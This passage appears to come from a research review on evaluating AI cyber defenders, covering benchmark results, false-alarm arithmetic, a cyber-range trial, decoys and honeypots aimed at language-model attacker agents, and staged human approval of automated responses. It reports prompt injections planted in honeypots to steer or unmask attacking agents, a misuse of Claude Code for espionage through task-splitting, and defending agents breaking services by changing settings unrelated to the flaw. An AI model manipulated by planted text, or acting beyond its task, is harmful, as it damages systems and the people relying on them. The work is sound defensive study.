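Some of that increase is unavoidable, since any defender loses more points to a more destructive attacker. To estimate how much of the loss a better defender could avoid, Rice and colleagues added a simple rule to KEEP that ordered restores based on perfect information about which machines the attacker controlled. This recovered 624.9 points, more than half the loss. No real defender has perfect information, but the comparison shows testers how much a defender could improve.

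### Unseen networks

The graph-based defender that coped with the slow attackers failed a different test. When the researchers changed the order in which CAGE 2 lists its machines, without changing the computer network itself, the defender's average score fell to -1,950.72, barely better than choosing actions at random. This version still took a fixed list of machines as input, like an ordinary neural network, so what it learned was tied to positions in the list.

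Reordering changed the scores of two more flexible graph-based versions by less than 2%. Adding or removing a single machine usually made little difference either. But both versions had difficulty when the researchers added eight user machines to the 13-machine network.

In Yawning Titan, the researchers trained defenders on one random network of 40 machines and tested them on 50 new networks. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best graph-based defender scored 0.996, compared with 0.168 for a standard design. Its score stayed nearly perfect on networks of up to 50 machines, but on larger networks it fell faster than the score of a simpler graph-based version, which had started slightly lower. An organisation that expects to grow should therefore test defenders on networks larger than its current one.

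### Adaptive attackers

Defences often do worse against attackers who adapt to them, as *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found for language-model agents.

A useful test gives the attacker a fixed number of attempts and lets it change its method after each one. The testers record how often it has succeeded after one attempt, after ten and so on, and how much it could learn about the defence. An attacker that learns nothing but has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. If the success rate rises faster than that, the attacker is probably learning where the defence is weak.

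The number of attempts also limits what the testers can conclude. A defence that survives 20 attempts might fail on the hundredth, and AI makes extra attempts easy.

### How many false alarms are too many?

Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, and 10 of them are malicious. A detector catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

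(10 × 0.99) ÷ (10 × 0.99 + 999,990 × 0.001) ≈ 1%

The security team gets about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day. The detector rarely misclassifies an event, but harmless events outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one.

The next table shows what happens if the false alarm rate falls while detection stays at 99%, assuming each alarm takes someone ten minutes to check.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Checking time a day |
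|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 168 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% | 18 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% | 3.3 hours |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 91% | 1.8 hours |

At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the organisation would need 21 people working eight-hour days only to check alarms. A large security team might cope with a rate of 0.01%. The hospital with two security staff would need a rate of about 0.001%, or one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events.

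Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add only one true alarm every ten days. It may even be worth missing a few more attacks to have fewer alarms to check. If the hospital's staff could check only 20 of the original 1,010 alarms each day, chosen at random, they would find a real one about every five days. A detector that caught only 90% of attacks but had a false alarm rate of 0.001% would give them about 19 alarms a day, nine of them real, and they could check them all.

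The detector would have to raise no false alarms on about 300,000 harmless events to show with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate is below 0.001%. That is less than a third of a day's traffic here. But the test should last much longer, because network events tend to come in groups and a short test could miss infrequent activity such as a monthly software update.

The test should also include ordinary users. Nyberg and colleagues ran their test network without an attacker and counted every sign of an attack as a false alert. In each 30-second step, the average chance of a false alert was 1.7% for each type of attack activity they tracked. It roughly doubled, to 3.3%, when simulated employees were sending emails, opening files and logging in to other machines. At that rate, each type would produce about eight false alerts in two hours. These rates are per time step, not per event, so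 they can't be used in the formula above.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

A defence can also harm normal service by breaking the system it is meant to fix. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, measured this in 23 matches between two AI teams. Each team had one agent to attack and one to defend, all running on the language model Claude Sonnet 4. Each team received an identical machine with security flaws and had 15 minutes to protect it and break into the other team's.

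| Result | Share of 46 team results |
|---|---|
| Attacker gained access | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and no attacker got in | 15.2% |

The defenders' advantage depended on how success was defined. Their patching rate was almost twice the attackers' access rate, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019). But defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and services went down. When a successful defence also required full availability, the advantage disappeared. When it required both full availability and no break-ins, the defenders' rate was lower than the attackers', though not significantly.

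The rates for patching and access aren't really comparable. Each defender started with full control of its machine, while the attacker knew only the other machine's address. A defender could succeed by patching any flaw, even one the attacker would never have found, but an attacker had to find a flaw and exploit it before time ran out.

The success rate also depends heavily on the definition of a successful defence. Attackers never got into 33 of the 46 machines, so counting only break-ins gives a success rate of 71.7%. The strictest definition gives 15.2% for the same matches. In some of the failed attacks, Balassone and colleagues couldn't tell whether the defence had worked or the attacker had missed the flaw.

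The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that attack and defence were equally hard. With only 46 results, the experiment couldn't rule out a large advantage for attackers. Under the strictest definition, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3.6 percentage point advantage for defenders to a 29.7 point advantage for attackers.

People had to redirect the agents at times, so the matches weren't fully autonomous. Two of the researchers, including the lead author, also work for Alias Robotics, which developed the agent software and which the paper recommends to defenders. The absolute rates are also out of date, since newer models can break into much better-protected networks.

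A better test of the defence would be to run the same attacker against identical machines with and without the defending agent, and measure how many break-ins the agent prevented and how much downtime it added.

### A test on a cyber range

Nyberg and colleagues published the most realistic of these tests in September 2026. They used Crate, a cyber range owned by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, to build a network of 37 virtual machines for tracking maintenance, spare parts and salaries. The network had four subnets, simulated employees and a standard monitoring tool. All the earlier tests of this kind that they found used fewer than ten machines.

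An automated attacker called Lore had two hours to break into as many machines as it could. In its "guided" setting, it took the fastest route to the payroll server and ignored machines off that route. In its "exploratory" setting, it chose targets more randomly and had more methods. The defender received new alerts every 30 seconds and could shut a machine down or cut it off from other subnets.

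The researchers compared four automated defenders:

- One did nothing.
- One followed a simple rule and acted on every alert.
- Vejde, a graph-based defender, learned by reinforcement in a simulator.
- A second version of Vejde learned in the same simulator, but with false alerts and missed attacks each added at a rate of 1%.

The two learned defenders trained for 2 million steps with varied attackers, starting points and networks. They then defended the cyber range without further training, so this directly tested the sim-to-real gap. Five people with experience reading security logs also tried the task, two against the exploratory attacker and three against the guided one.

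The table shows the average number of points each defender lost with simulated employees present, so lower totals are better. Defenders lost points for machines that the attacker controlled and for machines that they themselves shut down or isolated, and they lost more points for more important machines.

| Defender | Exploratory: attack cost | Exploratory: defence cost | Exploratory: total | Guided: attack cost | Guided: defence cost | Guided: total |
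|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Simple rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| Vejde | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 |
| Vejde trained with errors | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |

The skill of stopping an attacker did transfer from the simulator. Against the exploratory attacker, Vejde cut the attack cost by 83%. Removing some of the less important machines from the network made no significant difference to any defender.

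But Vejde shut down so many machines that its total cost was higher than that of doing nothing, whichever attacker it faced. Training with errors made it more cautious and cut its total cost by 40% against the exploratory attacker and 56% against the guided one. Its total cost against the guided attacker was still twice that of doing nothing. The 1% error rate in training may have been too low, since the real network produced false alerts at a rate of 3.3%.

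The version trained with errors beat doing nothing only against the exploratory attacker, and even that result is uncertain because its costs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4,745, and each combination of defender, attacker and user setting had only about eight runs. The researchers concluded that it was the best automated defender overall, which is reasonable for this network, but they also describe the approach as "far from being practical to a real organization".

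The results also depend on how heavily downtime is penalized. An outside party rated the importance of each machine, and those ratings led to large penalties for shutdowns. Based on the figures in the table, the penalty for break-ins would have to be about 3.4 times as large before the error-trained Vejde scored better than doing nothing against the guided attacker. A company that fears theft more than downtime might use such weights, but a hospital probably wouldn't.

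The five human defenders had much lower costs than any automated defender that took action, mainly because they were better at ignoring false alerts. Against the guided attacker, though, they did no better than a defender that did nothing. Five people are too few to show how well security staff in general would do.

Tests on the cyber range revealed practical faults that could easily go unnoticed in a simulator. Commands to shut down a machine sometimes failed because the monitoring tool's queue was full. An early version of the isolation command also cut off a machine's alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on it. In another early version, simulated employees turned machines back on after the defender shut them down.

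Some faults lasted through the whole evaluation. By mistake, the machine where the attacker started had no monitoring software, so no defender could see or remove the attacker there. Because of a mapping error, the defenders never received alerts about attempts to connect to other subnets. The defenders also assumed that every command had worked. Nyberg and colleagues suggest checking the network after each command, although a machine that has shut down can't confirm that the command worked.

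## Using decoys to detect and delay AI attackers

The automated defenders on the Swedish cyber range lost many of their points by shutting down machines in response to false alarms. A decoy should set off far fewer false alarms, because legitimate users have no reason to touch it. A decoy can be as small as one fake password or as large as a fake server, known as a honeypot. Security teams have used honeypots since at least the 1980s, mostly to catch or study human intruders and simple bots.

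### Why decoys suit language-model agents

In *SoK: Honeypots & LLMs, More Than the Sum of Their Parts?*, Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues divide attackers into scripted bots, language-model agents and humans. They argue that a honeypot that uses a language model to write its responses costs too much to use on bots and is unlikely to convince a skilled human. That leaves language-model agents as the most suitable target.

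An agent decides what to do next from the responses it receives, so a defender can influence it by controlling some of those responses. *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago et al., 2026) tested this by adding fake flags, decoy pages and misleading hints to capture-the-flag exercises without changing the solution. Agents that still found the flag typically took 20 more turns and used 2,000 more reasoning tokens than they did without the traps. The traps barely affected some agents, while others followed the decoys or submitted fake flags. Nobody had warned the agents about traps, so an attacker that suspects them might do better.

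The extra work matters because an agent has limited time or money. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) examines 300 runs in which an agent looked for flaws in open-source software. The agent spent 73.8% of its time checking suspected flaws, and checking one cost 11.1 times as much as coming up with it. A convincing decoy therefore makes the attacker waste effort on checking, the more expensive step. All the runs used the same language model, so the ratio may differ for other models.

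Agents also leave regular traces that a decoy can record. A model tends to write in its own style, and the software that runs it often cuts off slow commands after a fixed time.

Defenders can use these properties for three different aims:

- Reveal that an attacker is present and is an AI.
- Waste the attacker's time and money.
- Keep the attacker away from real assets.

A decoy can achieve one of these without the others. For example, an agent may spend an hour in a fake server and then break into the real one.

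Researchers began building decoys specifically for AI agents in late 2024, according to *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026). Reworr and Volkov put a honeypot on the internet that used prompt injections to make AI agents reveal themselves. Mantis, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, used prompt injections in fake services to disrupt an attacking agent or make it compromise its operator's machine. Compromising that machine amounts to hacking back, which may be illegal.

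CHeaT, published by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky in 2025, mostly exploited other weaknesses, such as language models' biases and limited memory. It protected all 11 machines in its tests, according to *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026). *Rouxii* also notes that the attackers in these early studies had no special knowledge of decoys.

### How likely is an attacker to touch a decoy?

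Suppose a network has 6 real hosts and 4 decoys, and an attacker probes 3 of the 10 at random. There are 120 possible sets of three, and 20 of them contain only real hosts. The probability that the attacker touches at least one decoy is

1 − 20/120 ≈ 83%

If the attacker recognises two of the decoys and skips them, it picks 3 hosts from the remaining 8. Now 20 of the 56 possible sets contain only real hosts, so the probability falls to

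1 − 20/56 ≈ 64%

The decoys would still detect most intruders if the attacker recognised half of them, but they would waste less of the attacker's effort. The average number of probes spent on decoys would fall from 1.2 to 0.75. Adding four more decoys would restore the detection rate to 83%, provided the attacker again recognised only half of them.

Real attackers don't choose at random, and one that finds a way in may never look at the decoys. In *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a small language model attacked a test service that held records and had a debugging page that leaked a real key. The model ignored every decoy, took the key and exported the records in six requests. The test was run only once with each of two kinds of decoy, but the result suggests putting decoys where an attacker has to go, such as in the place of a leaked key.

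### Keeping attackers away from the real target

In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) put a decoy page beside a page with a real flaw and adapted the decoy's responses to the attacker's behaviour. They tested eight attacking agents, running each three times with each of two language models. The agents succeeded against the real page in 46 of 48 runs without decoys and in 38 with AgentTrap. Two of the agents accounted for six of the eight lost successes, so success rates barely changed for most of the others.

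AgentTrap also tried to get each agent to hand over its operator's key for an AI service, which worked in 9 of the 48 runs. The language models behind three of the agents recognised this request as a trap and refused.

*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a fake server while the attacker explores it. A small language model generates files and records, and conventional software tracks them to keep them consistent. The researchers tested the system against four attacking models on 15 web applications, giving each model three attempts at each application.

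Without a defence, the attackers succeeded at least once in 29 of the 60 combinations. A set of 13 fixed decoys made no difference, because the agents ignored them or gave up on them after one or two checks. Cowrie, a widely used honeypot, cut the number to 19, an adaptive honeypot called HoneyLLMd cut it to 13, and AgentSnare cut it to zero. AgentSnare took up about half of the attackers' actions, and 89.5% of their claims of success rested on fake evidence.

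AgentTrap and AgentSnare both leave the real flaw within reach, so they protect it only while the attacker prefers the decoy. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, take that choice away in an experiment from November 2026:

1. Before any attack, an AI agent reads the application's source code and lists up to ten places that an attacker is likely to try. A second agent plans decoys, such as fake pages and fake credentials. Nobody tells either agent where the real flaw is.
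2. A router, the software that decides where each request goes, watches every visitor. It confirms a visitor as an attacker if the visitor opens a decoy, uses a fake credential or attacks one of the predicted places.
3. From then on, the router sends all of that visitor's new requests to an isolated copy of the application, which holds a fake secret.

Planning typically cost a little over $2 per application. The researchers compared this defence with using no decoys and with an extended version, in which a language model added more decoys during the attack and the router had extra rules. The two attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack system released in July 2026 that criminals and spies were using by late August. The table shows how many tasks ended with the real application compromised.

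| Attacker and tasks | No decoys | Planned decoys | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks used to design the defence | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 40 ARTEX tasks had no valid run with the planned decoys, mostly because ARTEX had used a forbidden web tool. Each task had only one run per defence. ARTEX had won 30 of the tasks without decoys that also had a valid run with them. On those 30, its true success rate with decoys could still be as high as 11.6% (95% confidence level).

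With the planned decoys, ARTEX's attacks still worked in 14 of the 40 original tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones, but on the copy. The router typically confirmed ARTEX as an attacker after five or six requests, in less than half a minute.

The decoys also made ARTEX's reports misleading. In 30 of the 120 ARTEX tasks that used either version of the defence, it reported a fake secret as genuine. In five of those 30 reports, it correctly identified another item as a decoy.

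The experiment lacks a comparison with a router that blocks confirmed attackers. Roh and colleagues acknowledge that blocking might have protected the real application just as well. Moving attackers to a copy could have an advantage if they don't notice, because a blocked attacker knows that it needs a new approach, but the experiment doesn't test for this advantage.

Each attacker also kept a single identity throughout, whereas a real one could change its address and start again as a new visitor. The researchers checked for false alarms with a simple program that followed links. The router never confirmed it as an attacker in 117 runs, but unlike real customers, the program didn't log in, search or upload anything. If the router confirmed a customer as an attacker by mistake, that customer would be stuck in the copy, because the router never moves anyone back.

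### Separating the effect of a decoy from the effect of a repair

After the small model ignored his decoys, Ghifiardi replaced the leaked key with a fake one. Any client that used the fake key automatically lost access for 15 minutes. This change both added a decoy and removed a real weakness. To separate these effects, he also tested a version with neither the leak nor a decoy. Another small language model attacked each version 20 times.

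| Condition | What the debugging page returned | Attacker exported the records | Attacker lost access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Repaired | An error | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Repaired, with decoy | A fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

With only the first and last conditions, the decoy would have appeared to stop every attack (p ≈ 0.000002). The middle condition shows that the repair was enough to stop them. Any study that adds a decoy and repairs a vulnerability at the same time will overstate the decoy's effect unless it also tests the repair alone.

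The decoy let the service's owner identify which client was the attacker, but the repaired service was just as safe without it.

However, the repair left no successful attacks for the decoy to prevent, so the experiment can't show whether decoys help against flaws the defender hasn't found. Preventing attacks with decoys would be most useful for those flaws, since nobody can repair a flaw they don't know about. The AgentTrap, AgentSnare and Gingerbread House experiments come closer to testing this because they left the real flaw in place, so their results separate the effect of decoys from that of repairs. None of them compares decoys with blocking the attacker.

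Ghifiardi's numbers also come from one simple service and a model with only 4 billion parameters. He told the model which pages to use, so the experiment didn't test whether it could find them. Even zero successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%.

In a separate test on Google's cloud, an attacker logged in to a honeypot and lost access to the real service 303 milliseconds later, even though it held a valid key. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The 303-millisecond figure comes from one measurement, but it suggests that a decoy can trigger a response much faster than a person could.

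In another trial, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions but found the fake one, chose to use it instead and lost access. On networks where AI agents do ordinary work, touching a decoy is therefore less reliable evidence of an attack. When a decoy catches a legitimate agent, a short, reversible loss of access does less damage than a permanent ban.

The hospital with two security staff could start with a single fake password, stored where an intruder would look for one. The staff would have time to investigate each alert, as long as they kept the hospital's own AI tools away from the password.

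### Can attackers learn to recognise decoys?

The main objection to decoys is that capable attackers will learn to avoid them. Cordeiro and colleagues tested this by giving the same attacking agent two sets of instructions, one with a briefing on known honeypots. Across three language models and 1,544 attack reports, the briefing raised the share of honeypots the agent correctly identified from 19% to 97%. It mistook a real service for a honeypot 0.7% of the time. The unbriefed agent had encountered nearly the same evidence but usually failed to interpret it correctly.

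Rates like these make a large difference in the example with 6 real hosts and 4 decoys. If the attacker recognised and skipped each decoy with a probability of 19%, it would still touch at least one about 77% of the time. At 97%, it would do so only about 5% of the time. (Both figures assume that recognising one decoy doesn't help with the others.)

Cordeiro and colleagues also found that an attacker could disable one common honeypot without its health check detecting the failure, and could make another give out false information. They reported the flaws to the maintainers. Defenders need to update and monitor decoys like any other software.

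*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) measured how much recognizing honeypots helps an attacker with a limited budget. The attacking agent faced 12 real hosts and 8 honeypots. It identified half of the honeypots before breaking in and all of those it tested afterwards. With $5 to spend on its language model, it confirmed an average of 3.66 real hosts, compared with 2.33 for an agent that chose at random. With $1, both averaged 0.33.

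These results probably overstate the attacker's performance, because the researchers set up the real hosts and the honeypots to differ on the property that the later check measured. They also ran only three trials at each budget.

A decoy can still help defenders detect an attacker that recognizes it, because the attacker usually has to send traffic to the decoy first, as it did in both studies. On an internal network, that traffic is already suspicious, so the defender could get an alert even if the attacker then leaves. The 5% figure is based on the assumption that the attacker can avoid this contact, so it may be too pessimistic about detection. A honeypot on the public internet doesn't have this advantage, because harmless scanners contact it all the time.

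Another response is to use decoys that attackers haven't studied. The briefing covered well-known honeypots, whose weaknesses researchers have published. AgentSnare's developers tested their system against Rouxii, the decoy-aware agent built by Cordeiro and colleagues. When AgentSnare defended the 15 real applications, Rouxii exploited none of them, compared with one when HoneyLLMd defended them and three without a defence. AgentSnare still took up 39.6% of Rouxii's actions. The test is weak evidence of protection because there were only three successes to prevent. Attackers would also have more reason to study AgentSnare if many organisations used it.

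Suspicion can also slow an attacker. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an experiment with 130 professional security testers in which those told to expect deception made less progress and worked harder, even when they couldn't reliably spot the decoys. An AI attacker may not react the same way. The briefed agent's low error rate suggests it would seldom avoid a real target out of caution.

### Identifying the attacker's model and software

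Knowing which AI is behind an attack can help defenders link incidents and choose which attackers to test against. Pasquini and colleagues, whose team includes researchers behind Mantis and the 2024 internet honeypot, built decoys for this purpose. Each offers something valuable, such as fake credentials, but requires some ordinary-looking steps first:

- The decoy asks which model is connecting, as if the service needed to know.
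- It requires a written record, such as a reason for a change. A classifier compares the text with samples from known models.
- A separate decoy identifies the harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. For example, it delays its answer to see when the harness gives up.

Two of the decoys identified the correct model from 15 candidates in 90% to 92% of runs. The harness test identified the correct harness from four candidates 92% of the time. Most of the success in identifying models came from asking them to identify themselves. Their writing alone identified the model in about half of the runs, compared with the 7% expected from guessing.

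The researchers then told agents running on six of the models to give a false name, and the agents did so in 92% of runs. The accuracy of the method that trusted the stated name fell from 95% to 8%. The method that used the agents' writing still identified the right model 77% of the time, compared with 81% when the agents had not been told to lie.

Pasquini and colleagues suggest ignoring the model name an attacker gives unless the defender has writing samples from that model. This rule raised accuracy from 8% to 79%. But all the false names belonged to models the defender had no samples from, which made the lies easy to catch. An attacker that claimed to be one of the 15 known models would still fool a defender using this rule.

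The new decoy obtained the correct name in 14 of 15 runs, while the older method of asking for it through a prompt injection failed in all 30. The agents noticed the injections, and many concluded that they were in a honeypot.

Even a correct answer identifies only the model and harness, which thousands of people may use, so it doesn't reveal who is responsible.

### What a network owner and an AI provider can see

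A network owner sees only the traffic and commands that reach its own systems, but the company that provides the attacker's AI model may be able to see the attacker's instructions, the model's answers and its use of tools against every target.

Anthropic described such a case in its November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. In mid-September 2025, the company detected suspicious activity by a group that it believes was backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Over ten days, the company traced the activity, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations.

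No single victim could have worked out those figures from its own logs. But each victim knew whether it had hired anyone to test its defences, which was harder for Anthropic to check. The attackers had split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company.

| | Network owner | AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| What it can see | Requests, commands and any use of decoys on its own network | Instructions, answers and tool use in an account |
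| Other victims | Usually invisible | Visible if the attacker uses the same provider |
| Was the activity authorised? | Can check its own records | Often has only the customer's word |
| Possible response | Isolate machines, cancel credentials | Close accounts, warn victims |
| Main gap | The person and instructions behind the attack | Attacks that use another provider or a downloaded model |

An attacker who runs a downloaded model on private machines has no account for a provider to watch. In one campaign that Pasquini and colleagues cite, investigators identified the model and harness only because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. Without such a mistake, decoys may be among the few ways to identify what an attacker is running.

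Decoys could also help a network owner and an AI provider work together. If an intruder takes a fake password that exists nowhere else, the owner can send it to AI providers along with the time of the theft. A provider that keeps the relevant logs could then search them for the password and find the account that used it.

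## Putting the system into live use

Even a well-tested defending system can shut down the wrong machine on its first day in a working network. It is safer to grant its permissions gradually and to decide before each step what would justify expanding or withdrawing them.

### Four stages of live use

At first, the system only reads the logs and records what it would have done. In the next stage, it recommends actions, which staff carry out. After that, it carries out actions once a person approves them. In the last stage, it acts without approval, but only when the action is easy to reverse. The table shows how the hospital with two security staff might set this up.

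| Stage | Entry test | Stop rule | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching only | Good results on a comparable network; an account that can read logs but change nothing | It slows other machines, or sends data somewhere the hospital hasn't approved | Close the account |
| Recommending | At least a month of watching, including a round of software updates; alarms that two people have time to check; most planted test attacks caught | Staff can't keep up with urgent alerts, or it ranks a real attack as harmless | Return to the old alert list |
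| Acting with approval | Staff have checked its recommendations against the evidence; each command works, and can be undone, on a spare machine | An approved action harms a patient service, or staff approve without reading | Remove its permission to run commands and undo any still in force |
| Acting alone on reversible steps | Enough correct actions to rule out an unacceptable error rate; a working off switch | It reaches a limit on errors or on actions per hour, or its model changes | Let its actions expire and go back to approval |

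The hospital should keep its old way of sorting alerts running until the system has been acting with approval for some time, so that staff can go back to the old way if they need to.

Watching carries little risk, but it can't show the effects of an action. If the system would have cut off a machine at 9:05, nobody learns how the intruder would have responded or which ward would have lost access to its records. The spare machine is also important because some commands on the Swedish cyber range failed without the defenders noticing.

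Staff who have approved forty good suggestions in a row may start approving them without reading them. The hospital can check for this by occasionally adding a wrong suggestion, which it blocks from running, and recording whether staff reject it.

### Testing defences like vaccines

Begoli, Bridges and colleagues (2021), in *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us*, propose stages for a whole market of products instead of one organisation. They work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which tests security tools for the US Navy. Their model is the trials that a vaccine goes through:

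1. Independent experts examine the tool's design and run small tests to see whether it could work.
2. Testers try it in a laboratory on many harmful and harmless programs. They also look for side effects and for weakness to known attacks on AI.
3. A large trial imitates a working network and the mix of threats found on real ones. A pilot on a real network follows.
4. Organisations use the tool, with continuous monitoring, and the supplier can recall it if it proves unsafe or ineffective.

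As a control, testers in the pilot would also place undefended honeypots next to nearly identical machines that the tool protects, and compare what happens to each group.

The team had the most experience with the laboratory phase. In one competition the Navy's testers ran antivirus tools on 100,000 files, and in another they launched hundreds of attacks on a network with simulated users. The team also saw the value of independent tests when it met with a few dozen companies, whose salesmanship tended to obscure the technical merits. But the two parts of the proposal that matter most for live use were still ideas. The team had not yet completed a pilot with honeypots, and it was unsure how to measure performance after wide release.

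The analogy with medicine fails mainly because attackers adapt. A virus can mutate, but an attacker can buy a security product and practise against it before the trial ends, and has more reason to if many organisations adopt it. A trial therefore measures protection against attackers who haven't yet studied the tool. Begoli and colleagues accept that no vetting can cover every possible attack, and they call the analogy an inspiration rather than an exact model.

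The placebo is also weaker than a medical one. The research on decoys found that a well-briefed AI attacker can recognise most common honeypots, so the attacker may treat the two groups of machines differently. It can also use an undefended machine as a base to attack the defended one next to it.

Successful attacks may also be too rare for a trial to produce a quick result. Suppose intruders take over 2% of unprotected machines a year, and a tool halves that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 2,300 machines in each group for a year. Begoli and colleagues suggest hiring attackers to speed up the process. That would help, but the result would then depend on how skilled those attackers were.

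Finally, a vaccine stays the same during its trial, while a supplier may retrain a security tool every month. Recalling a security tool is also difficult, because customers may have signed long contracts or be reluctant to give up something they have paid for. Independent testing, published results and monitoring after release do carry over from medicine.

### What a trial without errors can prove

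Suppose a system isolates 300 machines during a trial and every decision turns out to be right. Its true error rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent actions is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

On a large network where the system isolates 2,000 machines a month, a 1% error rate would mean 20 wrongful isolations. One error in 300 actions would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%, or 31 a month. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the system would need about 3,000 actions without an error.

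These figures hold only if the actions are independent and resemble later ones. If 250 of the 300 isolations came from one malware outbreak, the trial tested far fewer than 300 separate decisions. The trial also provides no information about attacks the system missed.

The same arithmetic helps set rules for stopping the system. An organisation that accepts an error rate of 0.1% should expect about two wrongful isolations in a month with 2,000 actions. If it stops the system at the sixth wrongful isolation in a month, it will stop a system with that error rate in fewer than 2% of months. If the rate rises to 0.5%, it will stop the system in about 93% of months. The organisation should stop the system immediately after any error that endangers a patient.

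A small hospital might isolate only ten machines a month, so reaching 300 actions would take two and a half years. Staff can collect evidence faster by checking which actions the system would have taken while it was only monitoring, and the vendor may have results from other hospitals. Neither is as good as evidence from real actions on the hospital's own network. Requiring approval indefinitely may be reasonable for the hospital.

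### Which actions need a person?

An action is a good candidate for automation if it is urgent, is easy to undo and would do little harm if taken by mistake. Cutting an office computer off the network for 30 minutes meets all three conditions. Wiping a server does not, because it may destroy data and the evidence of how the intruder got in.

Sometimes these considerations conflict, and a rough calculation can help. Let p be the probability that a machine is compromised, d the damage per minute if it is, t the minutes a person needs to respond, and c the cost of isolating the machine by mistake. If the person would always decide correctly, and isolation stops the damage, acting without approval is better when

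p × d × t > (1 − p) × c

Suppose the probability p that an attack is real is 80%, a real attack does 0.5 points of damage a minute, and approval takes 15 minutes. The expected harm from waiting is then 6 points. If wrongly isolating an office computer does 1 point of harm, the expected harm from acting at once is only 0.2 points, so the system should act. If the machine is a monitoring station in intensive care and wrongly isolating it does 100 points of harm, the expected harm from acting at once is 20 points, so the system should wait for approval.

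At 3 a.m., approval might take two hours. The penalty for waiting would then be 48 points, and the formula would favour isolating even the monitoring station. A hospital shouldn't simply accept that result. It could put someone on call, or give the system a narrower action, such as blocking the station's internet access while keeping its connection to the nurses' desk.

Security experts weigh similar factors. For *Navigating Autonomy*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 experts from 23 organisations between November 2023 and January 2024. The experts had about 15 years' experience on average, and most were managers. The researchers described five levels of autonomy and asked the experts which would suit their own tasks.

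| Level | How decisions work | Tasks the experts gave as examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision support | AI gathers information and a person decides | Risk management, drafts of security policies |
| 2. Human approval | AI proposes an action and a person accepts or rejects it | Patching or isolating machines in a major incident |
| 3. Human veto | AI acts unless a person stops it | Tasks with serious or lasting consequences, though experts found this level hard to apply |
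| 4. Execute and inform | AI acts and reports what it did | Automated penetration tests, firewall settings |
| 5. Fully automated | AI acts without reporting each action | Continuous monitoring, distributing and checking user privileges |

The experts were more willing to let AI act alone when a task was urgent and they could undo the result. Some would rather have a system react too quickly and reverse the action later than hesitate during a costly attack. One pointed out that ransomware can spread within an hour of the first infection, which leaves little time for human approval. The experts were more cautious about medical systems and critical infrastructure.

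Trust also affected the choice. Many experts would start an AI tool on minor tasks under close supervision and add more important ones as it proved reliable, much like the four stages above. They also wanted to see the reasons for its decisions. Seven said they did not trust AI.

These interviews show how experienced people reason about autonomy, but not whether their choices lead to fewer break-ins. Many of the uses were hypothetical, and the interviews took place before AI agents could carry out a whole attack. The most doubtful example is user privileges at level 5. An administrator can take back a wrongly granted privilege in seconds, but an intruder who has used it may already have created another way in. It therefore matters whether the consequences can be reversed, as well as the action.

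### The defending system as a target

A system that can isolate machines and change accounts is valuable to an intruder. For these tasks, many organisations use security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software, which connects security tools and carries out responses through them.

*A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) describes an attacker built to test the AI in security orchestration software. A language model sets the attacker's goals, and a program trained by reinforcement learning chooses each action. Each version of the attacker carried out 200 simulated attacks against H-MARL Expert, one of the leading CAGE 4 defenders.

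The combined attacker took over at least one more machine in 91% to 100% of attacks, depending on the version. The best of 14 language models working alone did so in 30%, and eight never did. Reinforcement learning alone also never succeeded, but the researchers used the rewards they had designed for the combined attacker, so that comparison probably makes the combination look more necessary than it is.

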